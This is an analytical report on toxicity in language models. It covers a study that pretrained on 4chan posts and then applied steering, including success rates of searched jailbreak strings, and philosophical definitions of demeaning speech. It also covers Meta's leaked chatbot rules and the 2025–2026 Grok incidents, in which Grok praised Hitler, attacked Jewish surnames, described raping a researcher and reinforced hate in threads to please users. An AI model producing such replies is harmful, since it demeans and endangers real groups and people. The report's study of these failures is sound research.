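Without any correction, the 4chan text made the model more toxic, as earlier experiments suggested it would. But with every correction method in the table, the model trained with 4chan text ended up less toxic than the one trained without it. Steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. Above 10%, their toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained only on C4.

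Steering also offered some protection against attackers who searched for strings of text that would make the model comply with harmful requests. Strong steering reduced the success rate of these attacks from about 80% on both models to 46% on the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5% on the one trained with it.

Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity scores, but it raised the loss of the 10% model from 2.62 to 3.23, so the probability the model gave to the correct token fell by a factor of about 1.8 on average. Comparing models with similar losses is fairer. With medium steering, the 10% model had a loss of 2.85, close to the 2.88 of the other model with strong steering. At those settings, the 10% model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Gehman's prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Weak steering did better by this standard, since it left the loss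 almost unchanged and still more than halved the ToxiGen score relative to the other model.

#### How far the result reaches

Most developers don't correct chatbots by steering, so the DPO results may matter more. They suggest that including 4chan text in pretraining also helps with methods other than steering, although it helped only slightly when the model was trained on example answers. But the comparison may overstate the benefit of the 4chan text, because the team used general-purpose training data for both methods, which barely lowered toxicity in the model without 4chan text. Training that model specifically against demeaning replies might well make it no more toxic than the model with 4chan text.

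The model was also very small by current standards. It scored between 31% and 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. A larger model has more dimensions and might represent toxicity separately without extra examples. It is also unclear whether the share or the amount of toxic text matters. Ten per cent of this corpus was about two billion tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain as much toxic text if only 0.02% were toxic. If the amount matters, large developers probably have enough already, even after filtering. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share by experiment.

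The study did not test adding 10% of some other informal text, such as polite forum posts. Posts from /pol/ are distinctive in many ways besides their hostility, so steering may work partly by moving the model away from the board's overall style. If so, the result would apply less to toxic text scattered across ordinary websites.

ToxiGen's prompts suit the subject because they concern 13 minority groups, but the toxicity scores are a particular weakness. Perspective often misses polite contempt, so a steered model could score well by becoming politer without becoming more respectful. The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. The list for the model trained on 4chan includes "Jew" and "Jews", and the other model's list includes "Gay". The researchers found these directions with a different set of labelled comments from the one they used for steering,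 so the steering directions may not be close to exactly the same tokens. But if they are, steering a model away from toxicity could also steer it away from mentioning the groups, which is the same kind of erasure that filters can cause.

No replication with a larger model seems to have appeared by late 2026. Trhlik and colleagues found that deleting toxic sentences reduced stereotyping. This is consistent with Li's finding, because they tested small models with no correction afterwards, and Li's uncorrected models also got worse with more toxic text. The closest comparison is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which removed text about AI from a corpus instead of hate speech. The difference between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training. If the same is true of hateful text, filtering it out would make little difference to the finished chatbot.

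The choice is riskier for a developer who lets anyone download the model, because users can switch the steering off. The model they would then have scored 49.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for the model trained without 4chan text.

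## Which utterances demean: definitions of 2024 to 2026

Toxicity scores often miss polite contempt, so a tester needs a definition of demeaning that does not depend on rude wording. Researchers have proposed several since 2024, and the definitions differ mainly in how much demeaning depends on what happens in people's minds.

### Words, acts and effects

Corvi and colleagues start from speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). The theory distinguishes three aspects of an utterance such as "Can you pass the salt?"

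- The **locutionary act** is uttering those words in that order.
- The **illocutionary act** is what the speaker does in saying them, here asking for the salt.
- The **perlocutionary effects** are what the utterance brings about. The other person may pass the salt, pass the pepper instead, or pour the salt on the floor.

A diner can ask for the salt without asking a question, by saying "This food needs salt!" A word list checks only the words used (the locutionary act), so it misses polite contempt.

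The philosopher John Searle later sorted illocutionary acts into five classes. Representatives describe the world, expressives convey feelings, directives tell people to do something, and commissives promise or threaten. Declarations change something because the right person says so, as when an official names a ship. Corvi and colleagues find demeaning utterances in every class except declarations. For example, "Avoid left-handed people if you can" is a directive, and a tester who looked only for false or insulting statements might overlook it.

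### Demeaning as an act

In this framework, a representational harm occurs when an output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. A social hierarchy gives some people or groups more power, status, privileges, resources and opportunities than others. Corvi and colleagues focus mainly on hierarchies that most of society experiences, such as race, gender, sexuality, religion and disability. "Women are terrible at math" affects one of these hierarchies, while "Sally is terrible at math" may just be a remark about Sally. The examples below again use left-handed people as a stand-in for such groups.

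An output that mentions a group entrenches a hierarchy only if it also presents the hierarchy as right, gives a reason for it, encourages people to act on it, or denies that one of the groups exists. A question about where local gay people like to meet, for example, mentions sexual orientation but ranks no one. A filter that followed this rule would keep much of the harmless writing that current filters delete because it contains a group's name.

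The illocutionary acts that have this effect are stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Corvi and colleagues distinguish them with two tests from linguistic anthropology. The first is whether the utterance presents people as similar or different. The second, authenticity, is whether it treats some characteristic as the mark of a true member of the group.

Stereotyping presents a group's members as like one another and unlike everyone else, and treats the shared characteristic as a mark of authentic membership. "Left-handed people are artistic" does this if it implies that a left-handed person with no interest in art is less left-handed. Demeaning also sets a group apart, and takes power or standing away from it, but doesn't treat any characteristic as a mark of authentic membership, as in "Left-handed people are a nuisance." Erasure treats people as similar by ignoring a difference that matters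 to them, as in "Nobody is really left-handed."

The team divides demeaning into 20 patterns, which fall into four families.

| Family | How it treats the group | Mild example |
|---|---|---|
| Stigmatising | Attaches disgrace to it, for example through insults or talk of disease, immorality or failure | "Left-handed people aren't that successful, are they?" |
| Othering | Presents its members as outsiders | "Left-handed people are just different from the rest of us." |
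| Simplifying | Reduces its members to a body part, a behaviour or one prominent trait | "Left-handed people are so brave, coping with our scissors." |
| Dehumanising | Likens its members to children, animals, diseases or objects | "Why are left-handed people always whining?" |

The question about whining counts as dehumanising because it attributes a small child's behaviour to adults, which suggests that they do not need an adult's rights. Each family also includes calls and threats to treat the group in the same way.

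#### How praise can demean

The team would call the remark about scissors demeaning even though it is a compliment. It reduces left-handed people to their struggle with a household tool, and admiring them for managing implies that nobody expected them to. Sheng's regard measure would probably score the remark as favourable, since it makes the group look good.

Corvi and colleagues found a similar case in FairPrism, a collection of 5,000 prompts and AI replies that people had labelled for stereotyping and demeaning. The speaker in one sentence compares women to Ferraris, which he admires but knows he will never get. The FairPrism researchers considered the sentence neither stereotyping nor demeaning, but Corvi and colleagues consider it both because the speaker admires women only as objects to acquire.

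Their reading of the Ferrari sentence is persuasive, but the pattern could also flag utterances that don't demean anyone. A tribute to the courage of refugees may match it almost word for word and still raise refugees' standing. The full definition excludes such a tribute because it requires that an utterance disempower the group. But a tester would then have to judge whether each compliment disempowers anyone, a judgement the patterns were supposed to make easier.

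#### Where the tests are weak

The authenticity test is hard to apply consistently. By definition, demeaning does not involve authenticity, yet one of the othering patterns is the claim that somebody is "not a real" member of a group, which is entirely about authenticity. It is also unclear whether "Left-handed people are clumsy" treats clumsiness as part of being a real left-hander or simply insults everyone in the group. The team expects its patterns to reduce disagreement between people who label text, but did not report a trial. A tester who mostly wants to know how often a chatbot belittles people could avoid the problem by counting stereotyping and demeaning together.

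According to Corvi and colleagues, these acts do harm by further entrenching a hierarchy, which happens as soon as a system produces the output, while changes in people's beliefs and feelings may come then or later. But it is hard to see what has changed in the world if nobody has yet believed, felt or done anything differently. If every utterance of the right kind entrenches a hierarchy by definition, counting the utterances is the same as counting the harms. That is convenient for testing, but it partly merges behaviour with its consequences, which the team had criticised earlier taxonomies for failing to separate.

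### Harm as a change in people's minds

In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) locate the harm in the people affected by a system's output. They object that most existing definitions describe only observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. These definitions seem to assume that anyone who meets a negative association will accept it, although people also reason about what they read. Also, not every negative association is wrong. A program that concealed a real link between low education and poor credit might approve loans for people without the support they need to repay them.

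They define a representational harm as a change in how people think or feel about a group, including their own, that may later hurt someone. A person may consider fewer careers or feel more stress. Members of a group may put pressure on one another to conform, and people may avoid another group altogether out of contempt. Psychologists already have questionnaires for many of these changes, such as the Social Phobia Inventory for social anxiety.

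Chien and Danks illustrate the definition with a real conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT for famous soccer stars. It named only men, including Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo. The answer insulted nobody and gave the user useful information, but a girl who read it might conclude that a professional soccer career was out of reach, and a boy might come to think of soccer as a male sport. Researchers could investigate whether this happens, but Chien and Danks did not measure readers' reactions.

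A tester could also judge the soccer answer without waiting for its effects, by treating it as a possible case of erasure. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, ask the tester to specify six things. Applied to the soccer answer, they might be:

- the target, women who play soccer
- the object of analysis, ChatGPT's list
- the base knowledge it should reflect, namely who the famous players are
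- the background conditions that it should not reproduce, such as the long neglect of women's soccer
- a better alternative, such as a list that includes the Brazilian player Marta
- the de-emphasis, which is the absence of women from the list compared with that alternative

Another tester might reasonably reply that the list is accurate because the most famous players are men. The scheme shows that the two testers disagree about the alternative, but it does not settle who is right. Corvi's definition of erasure covers only social groups and their members, whereas Liu and colleagues also include languages, histories and ideas.

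Measuring changes in people's minds is much harder than reading a chatbot's replies. A researcher would have to question users before and after a conversation, and might need to follow them for years. Even then, the researcher could not easily attribute a change to one chatbot. Frequent questionnaires would annoy users, and questions about their identity would raise privacy concerns. Chien and Danks therefore expect researchers to often rely on behaviour as an indirect sign of what people think. They would study some of the same behaviour as the researchers they criticise but draw different conclusions.

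Their definition is also very broad. Suppose a chatbot that used to describe every computer scientist as a White or Asian man starts to include women. Some men may then be slightly less likely to imagine themselves in the profession. Chien and Danks count this as a representational harm to those men, though a permissible one, because the men had no right to the earlier advantage. This may be consistent as ethics, but a measure of how often a chatbot demeans people should not count such a reply.

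Corvi and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary, since theirs covers acts and Chien and Danks's covers perlocutionary effects. That seems right for most purposes, because testers can count the acts while psychologists study the effects. But Corvi and colleagues would call a contemptuous reply harmful even if it changed no reader's opinion, and Chien and Danks would not.

### What hateful text does to readers

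There is some experimental evidence that contempt spreads through what humans say and write. In 1985 the psychologists Jeff Greenberg and Tom Pyszczynski had White students watch a debate between a Black man and a White man. Some students then overheard the researchers' accomplice use a slur for the Black debater. When he had lost the debate, students who had heard the slur rated him lower than those who had not.

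In a 2018 study, Wiktor Soral, Michał Bilewicz and Mikołaj Winiewski used surveys and an experiment to examine repeated exposure to hate speech in Poland. People who often encountered hate speech tended to find it less disturbing, and those who found it less disturbing tended to be more prejudiced. The surveys alone could not show which came first. In the experiment, exposure to hateful comments left people less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced against its victims than a comparison group. The results suggest that the effect comes partly from getting used to such language, which can happen even when readers don't believe it.

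Evidence about the people the text describes is weaker. Chien and Danks cite a study in which female soccer players performed worse when they believed women are worse at soccer tasks. Psychologists call this stereotype threat, and attempts to reproduce it in other settings have had mixed results.

Experiments on machine-written text have mostly tested advice and persuasion rather than insults. Hammaad Adam, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues came closest to this subject in 2022, when they asked 954 people, 438 of them clinicians, how to respond to mental-health emergencies. Without advice from software, the participants showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended calling the police, they did so more often in cases involving Black or Muslim men. The bias disappeared when the software only flagged a case without recommending a response. Readers can evidently adopt a program's bias when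 it is presented as an instruction, but the study did not test whether they thought less of Black or Muslim men afterwards.

Chien and Danks give reasons to think that chatbots could influence readers more than other people do. A chatbot writes fluently in the first person and usually does not mention whose opinions it learned from, so its answers can seem neutral. People also tend to believe statements they see repeatedly, and one chatbot can repeat a statement to millions. But a reader may dismiss an insult from a program as a malfunction. Until researchers compare the effects of the same demeaning sentence from a chatbot and from a person, it is unclear which has more influence, and the results for human hate speech are only a rough guide to the effects of chatbots.

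### Why demeaning might be wrong without any effect

Several philosophers hold that demeaning people is wrong even if it changes nothing. A common argument uses the case of two people who already despise a group as much as they can and who exchange slurs about it in private. Nobody else hears them and neither becomes worse, but most people still feel they are doing something wrong. One explanation is that they are endorsing contempt. This explanation is of little use for chatbots, which may have no attitudes to endorse.

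The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman defines demeaning without reference to the speaker's attitudes. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), she argues that to demean people is to treat them as having less moral worth than others, in a way that puts them down. A head teacher who seats Black pupils on one side of the hall and White pupils on the other demeans the Black pupils because of what racial separation has meant historically, whereas seating pupils by surname demeans nobody. The racial seating is demeaning whatever the teacher intended, and even if no pupil feels demeaned. Hellman adds that putting someone down requires some power or status, so an employee's insult to the boss is usually disrespectful rather than demeaning.

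Jeremy Waldron, in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), is more concerned with what hate speech does to a society. He argues that people need to go about their lives assured that others accept them as members in good standing. Posters and publications that attack a group weaken this assurance for its members and show other bigots that they are not alone. Waldron distinguishes this loss of assurance from offence, which he does not think the law should prevent. His account fits a chatbot that posts publicly, as Tay did, better than one that insults left-handed people in private conversations. But if left-handed people come to expect an insult whenever they ask a popular chatbot about scissors, they have lost some of this assurance too.

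Rae Langton argues that speech can itself lower a group's rank. Her work on this began in 1993 with a defence of the claim that pornography subordinates women. One of her examples is a legislator in apartheid South Africa declaring that Black people may not vote. The declaration takes away a right and makes the discrimination legal, as well as expressing and spreading a low opinion of Black people. It can do this because the legislator has authority, which most people who insult strangers lack.

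In *Beyond Speech Acts*, McGowan (2022) examines this problem through a fictional incident. A White man accosts an Asian woman on the street, blames her for the virus that cost him his job, and tells her to go back where she belongs. When a college president bans smoking, the president intends to change a rule, the college recognises that intention, and the president has the power to make the change. The man appears to meet none of these conditions. Other theorists suggest that he borrows authority from a long history of racism, from a state that protects his words as political speech, or from bystanders who do not object. McGowan doubts that any of these explanations succeeds, and even if one did, the man would still not be intending to enact a rule.

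McGowan's solution is that speakers change rules all the time without noticing. If she is talking to a neighbour about his dog and then mentions her own, "the dog" now refers to hers. She has changed what the neighbour can appropriately say next, and she did not need authority or intent to do it. She argues that this also happens in other activities governed by norms, so a racist remark could change how people are allowed to treat its target.

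The observation about conversations is convincing, but extending it to social rank is a much larger step. Anyone can change what "the dog" refers to with one sentence, but that is rarely enough to change how a society treats a group. McGowan leaves the full defence of this step to other work.

### Whether a chatbot can demean anyone

Under the most common account of speech acts, a speaker must intend to perform the act and intend the listener to recognise that intention. Corvi and colleagues say that language systems have no intentions. A critic could therefore conclude that a chatbot never demeans anyone, just as a parrot that repeats an insult does not insult the person who hears it.

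They reply that the meaning of a chatbot's output depends on how people interpret it under the conventions of ordinary speech. Drivers take "Turn left" from a navigation system as an instruction, although the device does not want them to go anywhere. Likewise, a reply that ranks left-handed people below everyone else is demeaning if readers would understand it that way. This account seems sufficient for classifying outputs, and it explains why a developer cannot excuse a reply by saying the program meant nothing.

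The drawback is that readers can disagree. A left-handed user may recognise contempt that a right-handed user misses, and someone else may see an insult in an innocent sentence. A tester could ask how a reasonable member of the group would take the reply, much as some courts do in harassment cases. This would leave room for judgement without letting any one person's reaction settle the question.

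Authority is a separate concern. A chatbot may be better able to demean people than McGowan's man on the street, because people consult chatbots for facts. If a chatbot says that a group is less intelligent, a user may accept it as fact, whereas few people would believe a stranger shouting the same thing. This gives a chatbot some power over how users rank a group, although it cannot take away anyone's right to vote.

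In McGowan's mechanism, the speaker needs no authority. Suppose a chatbot recommends a pair of scissors as "simple enough even for left-handed people". The word "even" presupposes that left-handed people are slow. A user can then naturally ask how long left-handed people need to learn to use the scissors, but a user who wants to object has to interrupt the conversation. The chatbot has changed what fits the conversation, whether or not it has a mind.

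In a 2023 paper that Corvi and colleagues discuss, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel rule out three kinds of speech act for a chatbot. Expressives are inappropriate because a chatbot has no inner feelings, commissives because it cannot follow through after the conversation ends, and declarations because it lacks the authority. The argument about commissives is weaker now that some chatbots can send messages and operate other software, and so might be able to carry out a threat. Corvi and colleagues would also rule out every act that stereotypes, demeans or erases, including plain statements.

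### Meta's rule on demeaning statements

In August 2025 Reuters published details of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries the Reuters report. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. They banned hate speech by Meta AI, the company's assistant, but made an exception for statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". Meta AI could, on request, write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than White people. The document said that acceptable outputs were not necessarily ideal.

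Jackson (2025) reports in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, however, that the rules prohibited outputs that "dehumanize people" on the same basis, such as a comparison of Black people to monkeys.

Corvi's definition does not support this distinction, because dehumanising is only one of its four families of demeaning. The permitted paragraph also demeans Black people, by stigmatising them as lacking a valuable quality, while the prohibited comparison likens them to animals. Dev and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction between disparagement and dehumanisation, but they used it to describe two harms and did not suggest that either was acceptable. The exception is compatible with the ban on hate speech only if Meta defined hate speech more narrowly than the HASOC task did. The task's definition covers ascribing deficiencies to people because of their group, which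 the permitted paragraph does.

The paragraph would probably count as demeaning on Hellman's account too, since people have long used claims about intelligence to justify treating Black people as inferior. For Chien and Danks, the harm would depend on the reader. A historian who wanted an example of racist argument might be unaffected, while a teenager might believe the paragraph.

The best defence of the rule is that the user asked for the paragraph. Austin set aside words that an actor speaks on stage, because the actor is not making the promise or threat in the script. A chatbot that writes a bigoted line for a novelist's villain is in a similar position. But Meta's example, as reported, had no fictional setting, and the user could post the paragraph where readers would take it as sincere.

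Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow the paragraph, and distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces the material itself. Meta had also relaxed its rules for users. Platformer's *Inside Meta's dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* quotes guidance that let people post that trans people are not real and are mentally ill. On Corvi's definitions, such a post combines erasure with stigmatising. A company can defend hosting it on grounds of free expression, since the opinion is the user's, but that defence is much weaker for text that the company's own product writes.

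The rules may also contribute to demeaning replies. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who obtained the document, says in Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta’s Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* that Meta's staff and the contractors who trained its models consulted it to decide what was acceptable. If they followed the exception, they would have approved demeaning paragraphs that users requested, and post-training would probably have done little to discourage such paragraphs. Such replies would then result from a company's decision as well as from anything the model had learned in pretraining. Reuters did not measure how often Meta AI wrote them.

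Meta confirmed the document was genuine. According to the version of the report in Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the company removed passages that allowed chatbots to flirt with children, after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. The company did not comment on the example about race and declined to provide the updated rules.

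It is unclear whether Meta has changed the exception since then. Meta has announced other safety measures, including alerts to parents when their children discuss suicide or self-harm with Meta AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*).

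## Grok and the dispute over causes, 2025 to 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X, formerly Twitter, when a user tags @grok in a post. On 8 July 2025, some of its replies praised Adolf Hitler and treated Jewish surnames as a sign of hatred for white people. xAI blamed outdated code, while Musk blamed first the users and then the training data. Several outside researchers suspected that xAI had changed Grok's training without disclosing it.

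### The months before

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts two earlier episodes from the same year. In February, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague for the change, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is no evidence. xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, and promised to publish Grok's prompts so that outsiders could check them.

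That month Grok also said it was "skeptical" that Nazi Germany had murdered about six million Jews. According to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change. An instruction about South Africa would not obviously lead to doubts about the Holocaust, unless the change went further than xAI disclosed or pushing a model towards one far-right claim makes it more likely to produce others.

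Musk complained that Grok sounded too much like the mainstream press. In June, Axios reported that he planned to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain it on the result. He said there was "far too much garbage" in any foundation model (the large model underneath a product) trained on uncorrected data. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training. Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real.

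On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the same holiday weekend, two new instructions appeared in the published system prompt, one to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and the other not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who thought the latest instructions were more aggressive than earlier ones.

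### Sixteen hours in July

According to xAI, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 added an old set of instructions to those @grok was already using. The next day a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok named her as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods, and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say" (Maginative, 2025). Antisemites use "every damn time" to comment on Jewish surnames. The account under Steinberg's name belonged to a troll.

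When asked which historical figure would best deal with such "anti-white hate", Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". When a user asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain. JNS's *Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content* reports that Grok wrote antisemitic rhymes in response to a photograph of eight Jewish men. Morrow and Eadicicco's *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots* reports that some users got Grok to write graphic descriptions of raping Will Stancil, a civil rights researcher.

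xAI switched @grok off at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, after some 16 hours. That evening the account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that no effective check of that kind had been running. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI launched its next model, Grok 4. The apology for "horrific behavior" came on the night of 11 to 12 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI said it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it.

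### The explanations compared

| Proposed cause | Proposed by | What it predicts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old instructions restored by mistake | xAI | Abuse from @grok alone, for 16 hours, mostly in hostile threads | Some replies had no visible hatred to echo |
| The published "politically incorrect" line | X users and some experts | Abuse from the weekend onwards | The wording is mild |
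| Manipulation by users | Musk, 9 July | Abuse after leading questions | Users bait chatbots every day |
| Hateful or poor training data | Musk, 12 July; outside researchers | Similar tendencies in every version of Grok | The abuse started and stopped suddenly |
| New training or a new model | Outside researchers | Abuse wherever xAI used the new version | xAI denies it, and nobody outside can check |

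#### The restored instructions

xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" and said it had found the responsible lines through "multiple ablations and experiments", which means removing instructions and seeing what changed. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines it identified. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok put pleasing the user ahead of its values and reinforced any hate speech already in a thread.

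The timing of the worst posts fits this account, and so does where they appeared, since xAI said that no other service had been affected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No* (2025), wrote the day after the posts that, by all reports, the public Grok had misbehaved but the Grok in users' private chats had not. If both used the same model, this is close to a controlled comparison.

The Steinberg reply is harder to explain. The visible provocation was a taunt about dead children, and Grok itself added the remark about the surname. An instruction to match the tone of a thread could make a reply angry, but none of the lines xAI identified mentions Jews. Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. That doesn't refute xAI's account, because Mowshowitz warns that a post can contain instructions to Grok that are invisible in a screenshot. Complete logs would settle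 the matter, but xAI's statement included neither logs nor the results of its experiments.

The restored instructions cannot explain one set of replies if Grok wrote them before 11 p.m. on 7 July. Asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes in its films, Grok answered that "Jewish executives" still dominated the major studios and that critics connected this with progressive content. Ha reported the exchange in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*. *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) places it shortly after Musk's announcement of 4 July, and Mowshowitz's account places it before the praise of Hitler.

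#### The published prompt

xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line after the incident, and many people took it for the culprit. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, doubts this in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. If one line was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he says, that would be like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape". Mowshowitz is very confident that the same line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Neither seems to have tested it, but xAI apparently did not think the line dangerous either, since The Decoder found a similar permission in Grok 4's prompt.

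Another edit may have mattered more. Mowshowitz quotes Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, as saying that a much larger change two days earlier had removed warnings about X posts and search results. Without such warnings, a chatbot could repeat claims from a hostile thread as fact.

In New York Times tests summarised by The Decoder, xAI's updates to Grok's instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the political questions by 11 July, especially those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The tests did not measure contempt for groups, but they suggest that a short instruction changes some of a model's habits much more than others.

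#### The users

Musk's first explanation is partly right. The question about a historical figure was a leading one, and several users worked together on the descriptions of Stancil. Messing accepts that manipulation played a part but doesn't think it accounts for all the pro-Nazi replies. Users had also been trying to provoke Grok the week before, so something else must have made it more compliant on 8 July. Microsoft's attempt to blame Tay's users had the same weakness.

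#### The training data

On 12 July, the day the apology appeared on X, Musk wrote that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt" but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model to be much better because xAI was being more selective about training data. His explanation seems to contradict xAI's statement that the model was not the cause.

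The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Musk was writing about the general difficulty of avoiding both a left-wing chatbot and "mechahitler", rather than the events of 8 July in particular. He had also complained of "garbage" in June, before Grok praised Hitler. On 13 July he wrote that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller one from the right. A corpus selected to correct that imbalance might contain just as much hate speech, or more.

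Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Morrow and Eadicicco that a model can repeat conspiracy theories only if its training text contained some, perhaps from forums such as 4chan. That is very plausible, although a chatbot can also pick up a theory from the thread it is replying to. Jesse Glass of Decide AI went further and said that Grok appeared to have been "disproportionately" trained on such text. Grok's posts do not show this, because GPT-4o also praised Nazis after further training on insecure code, and nobody took that as a sign that its training text was unusually hateful.

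Beacken and Becker (2025), in *Chatbot Grok Doesn’t Glitch—It Reflects X*, argue that Grok repeats the antisemitism that circulates on X and that xAI's design choices reward provocation. They concede that they have no access to the training data but say they don't need it. They may be right about the design argument, since the prompts are public, but they do need the data to support their argument about "polluted training data". Messing also thinks X may have become a more hateful source as moderation has declined, but a gradual change in the data would not explain a sudden change in the replies.

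#### A change in training

Messing thinks a different approach to pretraining or post-training would explain the episode better than the published prompt does. Foulds, Feldman and Pan, in an essay that State of Digital Publishing reprinted, suggest that Musk's plan to alter Grok's training data could be responsible. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read mentions speculation that xAI had trained Grok on the answers to Musk's request for divisive facts, but notes that retraining is slow and expensive. Read's own theory is that Grok was imitating Musk. Grok had answered a question about the financier Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk.

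Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that @grok was already running an early release of Grok 4, according to *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, an Associated Press report copied by Value the Markets. If so, the private Grok was a different model, and its good behaviour is not evidence for xAI's account. In Siebel School's *xAI will "Stick a band aid" on Grok chatbot* (2025), Ringer predicts that editing the instructions would make Grok only "a little bit better".

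xAI's denial is specific, and the company knows which model it was running. It also had an obvious interest in saying that the product it was about to sell was sound. An outsider with access to the older Grok 3 could have tested part of the claim by giving it the restored instructions along with threads from 8 July. If it had praised Hitler, the theory of a secret change in training would be much less necessary.

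Within days, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It has none, so it searched the web, found the viral joke about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. Willison quotes xAI's explanation and the line xAI added to the prompt, which tells Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions. The answer required neither hateful training data nor a provocative instruction, because the text came from a web search.

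### How instructions bring out what training supplied

Riedl told Morrow and Eadicicco that the "politically incorrect" line let the model use "circuits that typically are not used". He said added words often have very little effect but sometimes push a model "over a tipping point".

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has learned to write like many kinds of people, including hostile forum users. Let h be the probability that it replies in the hostile style, and q the probability that a reply in that style insults left-handed people. If replies in other styles never insult them, the chance of an insult is h × q. Training teaches the model what the hostile style is like. The system prompt and the thread are evidence about which style fits, and each multiplies the odds of the hostile style, h ÷ (1 − h), by some factor.

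In this invented example, the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and q is 60%. An instruction to match the thread's tone and not worry about offending people multiplies the odds by 10, and a hostile thread multiplies them by 50.

| Context | Odds of hostile style | h | Chance of an insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Instruction only | 0.01 | 1% | 0.6% |
| Hostile thread only | 0.05 | 4.8% | 2.9% |
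| Both | 0.5 | 33% | 20% |

A tester who tries the instruction in polite threads will find it almost harmless, which may be how such changes get past a company's checks. Deleting the instruction lowers the chance of an insult in a hostile thread from 20% to 2.9%. Cutting hostile text from the training data until the starting odds fell to 1 to 10,000 would have exactly the same effect. It therefore makes little sense to divide the blame between the data and the instructions by percentage. If training had supplied no hostile style, the odds would start at zero, and the instruction, which multiplies the odds, could not raise them.

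The July 2025 incident seems to fit this pattern. The instructions named no group, so the hostility to Jews must have come from training, live posts on X, or both. Yet the private Grok, which reportedly lacked the restored lines, changed little. The May incident was different because the instruction apparently supplied the "white genocide" claim itself, so training had less to contribute.

The causes may be impossible to separate, but responsibility is easier to assign because xAI chose the corpus, wrote the old instructions and accidentally restored them. According to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

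### The "vulgar" posts of March 2026

In March 2026, users on X started asking Grok for unrestrained "vulgar" comments. Elliott's *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* describes many public replies full of racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. When users asked it to insult football clubs, Grok falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, which killed 97 of them. It also produced abusive comments about the 1971 Ibrox stadium disaster and the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players.

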